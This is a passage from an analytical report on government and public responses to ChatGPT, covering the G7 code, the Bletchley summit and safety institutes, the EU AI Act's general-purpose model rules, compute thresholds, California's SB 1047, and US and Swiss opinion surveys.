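The G7 had no process on generative AI before ChatGPT. In May 2023, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima told their ministers to hold discussions on the technology by the end of the year, saying it was becoming increasingly prominent across countries. Those discussions led, on 30 October, to eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems. The code recommends testing for risks before and after release, reporting on models' limits and investing in security.

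### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain changed course during 2023. On 29 March, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, the government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and left the matter to existing regulators. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, which the announcement named as an example. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

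The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to Stanford HAI, 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed its declaration. The declaration focuses on frontier AI and warns that misuse or loss of control could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories agreed to identify the risks together and develop policies suited to their own countries, but the declaration did not oblige companies to do anything.

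Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the same time. The institute was to examine new models, do its own research and advise ministers, but had no power to demand access or to stop a release. Harris announced an American institute on 1 November, which the government placed within NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release.

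In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be left to mark their own homework. He also quoted the statement on extinction that hundreds of AI experts had signed in May. So the public argument for the summit was about models that did not yet exist, although ChatGPT had made people much more willing to listen to such an argument.

Government capacity can lag far behind what is announced. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) records that in August 2024 a new British government cancelled £1.3 billion of promised technology spending, including £500 million for AI research computing, because its predecessor had not fully funded it. The report also records that an international network of safety institutes, with ten members and over $11 million in research funding, first met that November.

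### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

The AI Act would have existed without ChatGPT, but its chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can serve many different tasks, would probably have looked different. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, told Reuters in February 2023 that ChatGPT had shown the opportunities and risks of AI, and that Europe therefore needed firm rules. In June the Parliament voted for separate duties for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, but negotiators reached a deal in December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

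The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 appears to have passed. Providers of such models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. These duties applied from August 2025.

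The Council text was a much weaker starting point. It would have left most of the details to the Commission and treated general-purpose systems mainly as something that might be put to a high-risk use. The final Act regulates the models themselves and adds duties for the most powerful ones. The timing of ChatGPT's launch helps explain the difference. It came while the Parliament was working on its amendments, during a policy window, a limited period in which public attention makes new rules politically possible. If ChatGPT had launched six months later, legislators would have had less time to rewrite the text before the December deal, and if it had launched two years later, the EU would have had to reopen a finished law.

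### The answers compared

| Measure | Under way before 30 November 2022? | Names generative or frontier models? | What officials said moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, March 2023 | No, but it enforced a 2016 law | Yes, ChatGPT itself | A data leak, unlawful data use, no age check |
| US Senate hearing, May 2023 | No, though Congress had held other AI hearings | Yes, ChatGPT and generative AI | Public attention; failure to act on social media |
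| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Yes, generative models beyond GPT-4 | Companies' duty to make products safe |
| China's interim measures, July 2023 | Partly, through the deep synthesis rules | Yes, generative AI | New opportunities, and risks such as false information |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Partly, through the Blueprint and NIST's framework | Yes, generative and very large models | Speed of change; fake images and voices |
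| G7 Hiroshima process, May to October 2023 | No | Yes, both | The spread of generative AI |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | No | Yes, frontier AI | Misuse and loss of control; the extinction statement |
| UK and US safety institutes, November 2023 | No | Yes, advanced models | The need for tests independent of the companies |
| EU chapter on general-purpose models, 2023–2024 | Partly, in the Council text | Yes, with large generative models as a typical example | The opportunities and risks that ChatGPT had shown |

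The middle column is the same in every row, so it does little to distinguish the measures. It rules out that governments simply carried on with their 2022 plans, but any sufficiently popular chatbot might have led to the same wording.

Six of the nine measures in the table had no real predecessor, including the summit and the institutes, which later did most to build up testing capacity. The other three were all attempts to write binding rules. Legislators and regulators therefore seem to have responded to ChatGPT mainly by redirecting rules already in progress, while the new initiatives tended to be ones governments could set up quickly and without passing a law.

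All nine also came after GPT-4. Governments mostly talked in the fifteen weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the record does not let us separate their effects. Perhaps ChatGPT prompted the measures and officials needed a few months to act, or perhaps officials acted because GPT-4 led them to expect further progress. If OpenAI had released both in March 2023, most of these measures would have come some months later under the first explanation and at about the same time under the second.

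Governments also responded by funding AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024) reports that Taiwan spent $7.4 million on its own language model, partly to counter Chinese chatbots, and that France spent about $44 million on some 1,500 new chips for a public supercomputer. These sums are small compared with private investment, but such spending brings stronger AI closer, and a count of new rules would not include it.

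### Counting bills, speeches and witnesses

Stanford HAI, a university research institute, publishes yearly counts of AI in politics. The two figures for 2023 in each row below differ because the institute changed its methods between editions, so figures can be compared within each pair of years but not across the whole row.

| Worldwide or US count | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 1,247 to 2,175 | 1,557 to 1,889 |
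| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 to 181 | 171 to 221 |
| AI laws passed worldwide | 39 to 28 | 30 to 40 |

Stanford HAI took the rise in mentions as a sign that systems such as ChatGPT had caught policymakers' attention. That is plausible, but mentions had already been growing by about 37% a year, multiplying by nearly 6.5 between 2016 and 2022. At that rate, legislatures would have mentioned AI about 1,700 times in 2023, so the earlier trend accounts for roughly half of the increase. This estimate is rough because it assumes steady growth and the set of countries changed slightly between editions.

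The break is much clearer in US congressional hearings on AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 5 witnesses appeared at these hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. If the number had kept growing at its 2017 to 2022 rate, it would have reached only about 23 in 2023. These figures also qualify Hawley's remark, because Congress was already holding hearings on AI a year earlier, though they were few and far less prominent. There were still 102 witnesses in 2025, so the interest outlasted the first excitement.

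Some of the increase in American AI bills from 2022 to 2023 would have happened without ChatGPT. Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and members reintroduce many of them in the first year of the next one, and 2023 was a first year. But the number of bills rose again in 2024, the last year of that Congress, so the cycle cannot be the main explanation.

Very few of these bills became law. Congress passed one AI bill in 2023 and four in 2024, while American states passed 49 and 131, according to Stanford HAI. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed the most ambitious state bill, which would have required safety testing of frontier models before release. The number of new AI laws worldwide fell in the year after ChatGPT's release, and 2022 was still the record year in the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index. Legislatures usually need more than a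 year to pass a law, so the 2023 counts are a much better measure of attention to AI than of new rules.

Such counts also include any law that contains the words "artificial intelligence", so a law with one sentence on AI counts as much as one wholly about it. Of the 28 laws passed in 2023, Stanford HAI judged only two to be mainly about AI and eight to mention it in passing. A large bill with several AI provisions counts once. The counts leave out Italy's order, the White House commitments, the Bletchley declaration and the safety institutes, because none of these are laws. They also do not show whether anyone enforces a law, or whether its purpose is to restrict AI or to promote it.

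### Letters, warnings and money

Events other than the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 might also have prompted governments to act in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Hinton and Altman.

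Some of these warnings came too late to have caused some of the measures. China's draft rules and the British taskforce preceded both Hinton's announcement and the extinction statement, and the G7 leaders met before the statement. Only the pause letter came early enough to affect the first measures, and the Italian regulator acted for privacy reasons unrelated to the letter's. The warnings look most important for the later measures. In April a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act said they shared some of the pause letter's concerns and called for a world summit on very powerful AI. Sunak announced his summit a week after the extinction statement, and later quoted the statement. The British white paper of March had shown little of this urgency, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both already out. This suggests that the releases alone did not persuade the British government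 that extreme risks needed a summit.

However, the releases may have prompted some of these warnings, so it would be a mistake to count their effects separately. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its reference point and objected to an out-of-control race. If GPT-4's release led people to write the letter, and the letter moved politicians, then the release influenced them through the letter. Hinton's case is more mixed. He was worried about the competition between Google and Microsoft that followed ChatGPT, but he had also been impressed by PaLM, a language model he knew from working at Google, which could explain jokes. He might therefore have been somewhat alarmed even without a public launch, though fewer journalists would probably have been interested.

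Philanthropy is more plausibly an independent cause. Donors concerned about catastrophic risks from AI had funded research and policy work for years before ChatGPT. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Companies lobbied too, and OpenAI's paper of September 2022 shows that they had started before the launch. Neither philanthropy nor lobbying easily explains the timing, because both were under way in 2022, when no government was planning a summit or a testing institute. They may better explain what governments chose to do. The same chatbot led an Italian regulator to ask about privacy and a Chinese one to ask about political content, while the governments in London and Washington, where people concerned about catastrophic risk had the best access to officials,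 set up institutes to test frontier models.

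## Assessments of the response: haste, hype and company influence

Many observers agree that ChatGPT pushed governments to act but think the results were poor. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) describes the proposals as "fast-fix sound bites caught in slow-moving legislative processes". Other critics say that officials chased speculative dangers or let AI companies set the agenda. These criticisms matter for OpenAI's claim because rules that legislators write in a panic or companies write for themselves may do little to protect anyone.

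### Haste and preparation

The EU AI Act as a whole is hard to call hasty. The Deccan Herald reported in December 2023 that the EU had taken advice for three years before publishing its draft. A group of 52 advisers first met in 2018 and later made 33 recommendations, and a parliamentary committee held nearly 50 hearings and meetings. The draft still left out the kind of model behind ChatGPT, although Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, had sent back 20 pages of comments on it. Officials had decided in 2020 to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

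Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm go further in *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis in the summer of 2023. They reject the familiar story that the law lags behind technology, because governments helped to create the technology that supposedly surprised them. Governments had been paying for AI research and drawing up national AI strategies since at least 2017. Doezema and Frahm also attribute the gap in the EU draft partly to lobbying by large technology companies.

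The hurried part of the Act was its chapter on general-purpose models. These models were among the topics still open before the last round of negotiations in December 2023 (Council of the EU, 2023). Even after the deal, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* called it completely unclear which developers the stricter rules covered. Yet this chapter began to apply on schedule in August 2025, while in 2026 legislators postponed the much better prepared rules on high-risk uses. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) called the changes of 2026 "more cosmetic than real" and said they mainly bought time. Applying on time does not show that the general-purpose rules are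 good, but long preparation clearly did not guarantee that the high-risk rules would work.

China is a more doubtful example of failure. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, calls China's deep synthesis rules obsolete because the regulator needed new ones within a year. That seems too strong, since the second set built on the first. Such quick revision is also close to Reuel and Undheim's recommendation that governments set minimum standards early and keep improving them.

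### Compute thresholds

The best evidence of haste is in the compute thresholds, which count all the operations in a training run and were set at 10²⁶ in Biden's order and 10²⁵ in the EU Act. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer would therefore need about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks to reach 10²⁵, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. The thresholds were easy to misunderstand. Reuel and Undheim, and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, describe them as operations *per second*, which is a measure of a computer's speed, not the size of a training run.

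Officials seem to have based both thresholds on the models that existed at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), says that the EU probably chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The American threshold was high enough to exempt all of them and cover the next generation. Neither threshold was an estimate of how much computation makes a model dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that favoured binding rules, had admitted in its appendix in July 2023, three months before the White House published its threshold, that its authors did not "yet have confidence in a specific, sufficiently precise regulatory definition".

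Still, Heim and Koessler give good reasons to use training computation. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and more computation generally produces a more capable model. A threshold based on it also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $10 million and one of 10²⁶ about $104 million, assuming newer chips at $2 an hour and an extra 50% for failed attempts. Testing a model's capabilities would be a better guide to its danger, but it can't be done before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore defend a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should look at more closely. They found that the American and European rules mostly used it this way.

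A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers spend more. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 20 months. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in March 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations and two above 10²⁶ as of April 2025, and forecasts 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, because they thought regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the forecast is right, a 10²⁶ threshold would soon cover too many models as well. They also suggested keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would last longer.

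More efficient training creates the opposite problem. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model from 2023 with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026, well below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that have become ordinary and miss some that would have alarmed legislators when they set it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler mention society's adaptation as a reason to raise it, since a model is less dangerous once institutions can cope with the attacks it makes possible.

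Reasoning models made matters worse because they work through a problem at length before they answer, so a developer can get better results by using more computation on each answer and less on training. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, six weeks after the EU Act entered into force. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that once required 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ in a system that compensates by using more computation when answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says this threatens the entire approach, though it adds that many such techniques stop helping after a certain point. Erben and colleagues admitted that they would probably not have foreseen the change a year earlier, so it would be harsh to blame legislators for missing it in 2023.

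Defenders of the thresholds reply that officials always meant them to be provisional. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls its threshold "initial" and says that it "should be adjusted over time". Reuel and Undheim are mistaken when they write that the Act has no provision for adjusting it. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, and can apply the same rules to a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

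But the Commission was slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still listed the threshold as 10²⁵. In the United States, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had revised its threshold.

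The critics are therefore right that the thresholds were set hastily, but setting them wrong probably did only modest harm. The American rule required reports and did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A threshold that is too low mostly creates extra work for companies and regulators, while one that is too high is more serious if officials take it as proof that models below it are safe.

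### The Insight Forums and the influence of companies

Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote a law. He held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. The Deccan Herald reported that Altman and Elon Musk attended the first, along with the chief executives of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Schumer also invited critics of the industry, including the union leader Liz Shuler and the civil rights advocate Maya Wiley. Hawley objected to letting the largest companies advise Congress in private.

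Very little legislation followed the forums, and Congress passed no general AI law. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI and left Senate committees to write the rules. The forums may have improved senators' understanding, but there is no public transcript that would let readers check this or compare the executives' requests with senators' later proposals.

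AI companies had a lot of access to lawmakers. The Deccan Herald reported that Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of 2023, and that OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists. Clark had given AI tutorials in Washington for years, usually to a few aides, but after ChatGPT's release lawmakers filled the room. This is good evidence that the release made lawmakers want to learn about AI, and it also shows that they were learning from AI companies.

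Companies had even more say over the White House commitments. In May 2023 the administration asked Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draw up rules for themselves. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the commerce secretary sent his company's suggestions back with instructions to add more. The final commitments included outside testing, which most of the companies were already doing. So critics can fairly say that voluntary pledges stood in for law, but it is less clear that the pledges prevented one, because Congress had no law close to passing and the administration added its binding reporting rule three months after the pledges.

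Company influence predated ChatGPT, however. Doezema and Frahm count at least 26 of the EU's 52 AI advisers in 2018 as having ties to large technology companies. ChatGPT increased the demand for expert advice, and companies were already well placed to supply it.

Some critics suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies seek rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Altman's support for a national AI regulator in May 2023 fitted this suspicion, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that some AI labs supported a compute threshold. But a company that wanted such a barrier should have welcomed binding rules when legislators proposed them. OpenAI had lobbied to lighten the EU Act, and in 2024 it opposed California's bill. This looks more like ordinary lobbying to avoid costs than a deliberate plan to shut out rivals, though it also suggests that the companies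 committed themselves to very little by asking for regulation in general.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have turned many of the voluntary promises into law. It covered models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Clark estimated that these two thresholds were almost equivalent in early 2024. As computing became cheaper, the cost threshold would have exempted a growing number of models above the computing threshold.

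Developers of these models would have had to:

- write a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage;
- keep the ability to shut the model down;
- report safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raised concerns.

The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

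Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the bill. ABC News reported that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10²⁶ operations. That objection is weak because the bill would still have let a developer build the model after taking precautions. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, made the better objection that there was "no clear scientific support" for using computation as a measure of risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, added that a small but widely used product could do more harm than a huge experimental one. OpenAI argued that regulation of frontier models belonged with the federal government.

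Wiener replied that developers had already tested existing models for the most hazardous abilities, so setting the threshold above those models was a clear way to exempt harmless ones. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after Wiener accepted several, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, conceded that the thresholds might not cover exactly the right models but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

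Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first argument is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it supports a broader law at least as well as it supports no law.

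Haste does not explain this failure very well. Wiener introduced the bill more than a year after ChatGPT's release and amended it repeatedly. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that critics kept opposing the bill despite substantial concessions, and he expected them to be more effective next time. He was only half right, because California enacted another Wiener bill, SB 53, in September 2025, though it mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

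### Did future dangers displace present ones?

SB 1047 was almost entirely about disasters that had not happened, a focus critics thought was typical of the response to AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers responded to the March 2023 pause letter by arguing that it distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

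Most of the measures of 2023 and 2024 addressed present harms such as privacy violations, discrimination and fraud, which is evidence against the charge that speculative dangers had displaced them. The Italian regulator acted on privacy, the EU kept its rules on hiring and policing, and only one of Schumer's nine forums was mainly about doomsday scenarios. Newsom signed several narrower AI bills, including some on fake sexual images, in the same month as his veto. The charge fits Bletchley and the safety institutes much better, since governments set them up largely to deal with future models. Even in those cases, it is hard to show that the money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms.

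The measures differ so much that a single verdict on the response would be misleading.

| Measure | Was it rushed? | Did companies shape it? | Was it mainly about future dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Quick, but under an existing law | No | No |
| China's interim measures | Quick, but built on earlier rules | Unclear | No |
| White House commitments | Yes | Yes, they helped write them | Partly |
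| Reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 | Yes, at least the number | Some labs supported a threshold | Yes |
| EU chapter on general-purpose models | Yes, unlike the rest of the Act | They lobbied, but the rules are binding | Partly |
| Bletchley summit and safety institutes | Set up within months | Partly, since testing needed their consent | Yes |
| Insight Forums | No, and they produced no law | Executives were prominent | No |
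| SB 1047 | No | Several large ones opposed it | Yes |

### Whether advocates asked too much of the policy window

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the think tank KIRA, is more sympathetic to the aims of this policy than most of its critics are. He thinks the risks are real and that AI safety advocates tried to get too much out of the attention that followed ChatGPT.

His main reason is that the policy window opened before AI could do most of the things advocates feared. To justify strict rules, they had to describe dramatic future dangers, and their careful qualifications got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to think that AI-assisted biological weapons were a much more urgent problem than the evidence showed. When later studies found limited risks from current models, the advocates lost credibility. Rules about future dangers are also easy to oppose because their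 burdens are immediate, while their benefits come later and consist of disasters that don't happen.

Leicht's account complicates OpenAI's argument for releasing models while the stakes are low. It suggests that low stakes also make it hard to pass laws, because voters and legislators have not yet seen the harm. Early release may therefore help people learn about AI much more than it helps them regulate it.

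Leicht also thought that advocates had made political enemies along with their allies. In Europe, for example, they defended rules on general-purpose models as part of a very large law that many businesses and right-wing parties disliked. He would have preferred them to concentrate on the safety institutes, which met little opposition when governments founded them and then gained expertise. The institutes would then have had the standing to recommend rules once the dangers were clearer. He warned that the American institute was still vulnerable because it depended on Biden's order.

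His advice assumes that there will be other opportunities. He expected smaller AI accidents to raise awareness anyway. If he was right, ChatGPT's release deserves less credit for raising it. He accepted that his case is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, and that anyone who saw 2023 as the only chance should have pushed harder.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the industry to slow down and asked for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had written much of this into law in August 2025. EU legislators drafted those rules in a hurry, when the dangers were still mostly hypothetical, but if they had waited for the clearer evidence Leicht wanted, the EU would probably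 have had no such rules in force when Amodei made his appeal.

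## Surveys and experiments: what the public learned and came to think

Leicht's account suggests that early releases teach people about AI more than they help governments regulate it. Surveys and experiments give some evidence on what people learned, but most measure whether people welcome AI or worry about it. These attitudes can change without anyone learning anything, so it helps to look first at whether people knew the technology existed and what it could do.

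### Awareness and understanding

Almost everyone in Switzerland had heard of ChatGPT within nine months of its release. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,488 Swiss adults in July and August 2023, in which only 3.6% had not heard of it. A few respondents may have said they knew the name when they did not, since the survey did not include an invented product to detect false claims.

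Before ChatGPT, most people had ignored similar technology. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) covers about 3 million English-language posts about generative AI tools from January 2019 to March 2023. Some 1.75 million mentioned ChatGPT, which was available for less than four months of that period. GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to developers since June 2020, appeared in only 237,000 posts over nearly three years. Per month, people mentioned ChatGPT roughly 60 times as often. Interest also extended well beyond programmers. Of the 30 occupations identified from user profiles, all but streamers posted about generative AI at least as much as their usual presence on Twitter would predict.

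People in China discussed ChatGPT even though OpenAI did not offer it there. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found 145,219 posts about it on the Chinese network Weibo in the five months after its release. That was about 16 times as many posts per month as Baidu's chatbot later received.

This is fairly good evidence that the release caused the awareness. ChatGPT was a modest technical advance on models that developers could already use, and it differed mostly in that anyone could talk to it for free. Technical progress alone had not drawn this kind of attention. A rival's free chatbot might have drawn it a few months later, but the cause would still have been a release.

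There is much less evidence on what the public understood. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave 11,004 adults a six-question quiz on where they might meet AI in daily life, and 30% answered every question correctly. In another Pew quiz in May 2023, about a third of adults knew how large language models such as ChatGPT produce their answers. The quizzes asked different questions and both came after ChatGPT's launch, so they show roughly how much people knew but not whether they learned it from the release.

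The Swiss survey came close to measuring whether public understanding of AI changed after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, Baumann and colleagues asked people how well they understood terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", but they dropped these questions from the 2023 survey and kept only a general scale of digital skills. That scale covers familiarity with things like phishing and spyware, and the average score barely moved, from 3.29 to 3.34. Both the dropped questions and the scale relied on people rating themselves, as did a German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023, which asked how well informed they felt about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the German survey and found that whether people had heard of the EU's planned rules depended mainly on whether they were interested in AI and looked for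 information.

Some survey answers suggest that many people did not understand AI well. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute, a non-profit, asked 1,099 US adults in its AIMS survey whether any existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% said yes and 38% were not sure. Few specialists would say yes. In a second sample, recruited through the website Prolific, only 11% thought that sentient AI existed. In that sample, 64% of people had conversed with an AI, compared with 29% in the first. Using chatbots may have taught them something, but they were also better educated, which could explain the difference.

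### A Swiss survey before and after ChatGPT

Baumann and colleagues had first surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT's release. The two surveys had different respondents, but both times a polling company set quotas for age, gender and language region and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents read a definition of AI, with examples such as digital assistants and facial recognition, and an instruction to disregard the superhuman machines of films.

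They then considered seven decisions that an AI system might make:

- identifying fake news on a social network;
- setting an insurance premium;
- granting a loan;
- making a medical diagnosis;
- choosing a job applicant for interview;
- ending a patient's therapy;
- releasing a prisoner.

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. They also said who should make it: AI alone, AI with a human checking it, a human with advice from AI, or a human alone.

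Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Support for leaving the decision to humans alone rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together in some way, though this share fell from 72.1% to 66.7%. Demand for human control rose significantly for five of the seven decisions. The paper says in one place that acceptance fell significantly for four decisions, and in another that it did so for five.

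Women's acceptance fell significantly for five decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. University graduates hardly changed their views, but people with less education became more critical.

It is tempting to credit ChatGPT with all of this, but two surveys cannot isolate its effect:

observed change = effect of ChatGPT + effect of everything else that happened in between + chance differences between the samples

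Tests of statistical significance deal only with the last term. The eighteen months between the surveys also included the release of public image generators and GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction. Some events had nothing to do with AI, such as the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in March 2023, which may have changed how people felt about lenders making decisions by computer.

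A control group of similar people who lived through the same months without ChatGPT would solve this problem, because researchers could subtract the change in their views from the change in everyone else's. No such group existed in Switzerland, where nearly everybody had heard of the product. Several earlier surveys would have partly made up for this by showing whether acceptance was already falling. With only one earlier survey, researchers cannot distinguish a slow decline over many years from a sudden drop after November 2022. Baumann and colleagues therefore describe the change as an association and say that they have not identified its causes.

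### Longer series from the United States

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about AI more often, including two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes respondents feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
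|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey makes this series more informative than the Swiss one. Concern had barely moved in the preceding year, so the 14-point jump by the following summer was probably not part of a long decline in enthusiasm. The 2021 question described AI slightly differently, so the comparison with that year is less exact. Whatever changed American opinion happened between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. The second Swiss survey took place at almost the same time as Pew's summer survey, and opinion moved in the same direction in both countries.

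That period still includes the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and the public warnings about extinction, some of them partly prompted by the releases. The December survey suggests that the launch alone had little immediate effect, although many Americans had probably not yet tried ChatGPT or even heard of it.

The overall balance between concern and excitement about AI hardly changed after August 2023, even though developers released much stronger models. But more specific worries grew. The share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Young adults also became much less optimistic. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited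 fell from 25% to 11%.

The AIMS survey also polled Americans before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. It rose by four points in each interval, so these figures show no clear break at the release. *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* reports that people also expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that only 23% trusted AI companies.

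The results also depend heavily on who is surveyed. Only 57% of Prolific respondents supported the ban in 2024, nine points below the main sample in the same months. That gap is larger than the main sample's total change over three years. Anyone who compared a representative survey from before ChatGPT with a Prolific survey from after it would conclude that Americans had become slightly more relaxed about AI.

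### Sentiment on Twitter and Weibo

People were much more positive about AI on Twitter than in surveys. Miyazaki and colleagues found that posts about generative AI were mostly positive, and that people in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive. Illustrators were a clear exception, mainly because developers had used artists' work to build image generators. Posts about AI in general rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the topic that grew most was related to cryptocurrency. A lot of the new attention was therefore hype from people who wanted to make money, which is hard to count as the public learning about AI.

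The surveys are a better guide to public opinion than social media because they also reach people who would never post about AI. People who enjoy a new tool are more likely to share a screenshot than people who feel vaguely uneasy about it.

The Weibo study seems to show people becoming more comfortable as AI improved. Tian and colleagues used a language model to classify posts about ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the period before GPT-4's release with the seven weeks after it. Among posts on exams and cheating, the negative share fell from 41.9% to 23.7% and the positive share rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Among posts on homework, the positive share rose from 4.7% to 17.9%. The researchers suggest that attitudes may have shifted because people had become more familiar with ChatGPT and schools had started using countermeasures such as detection tools.

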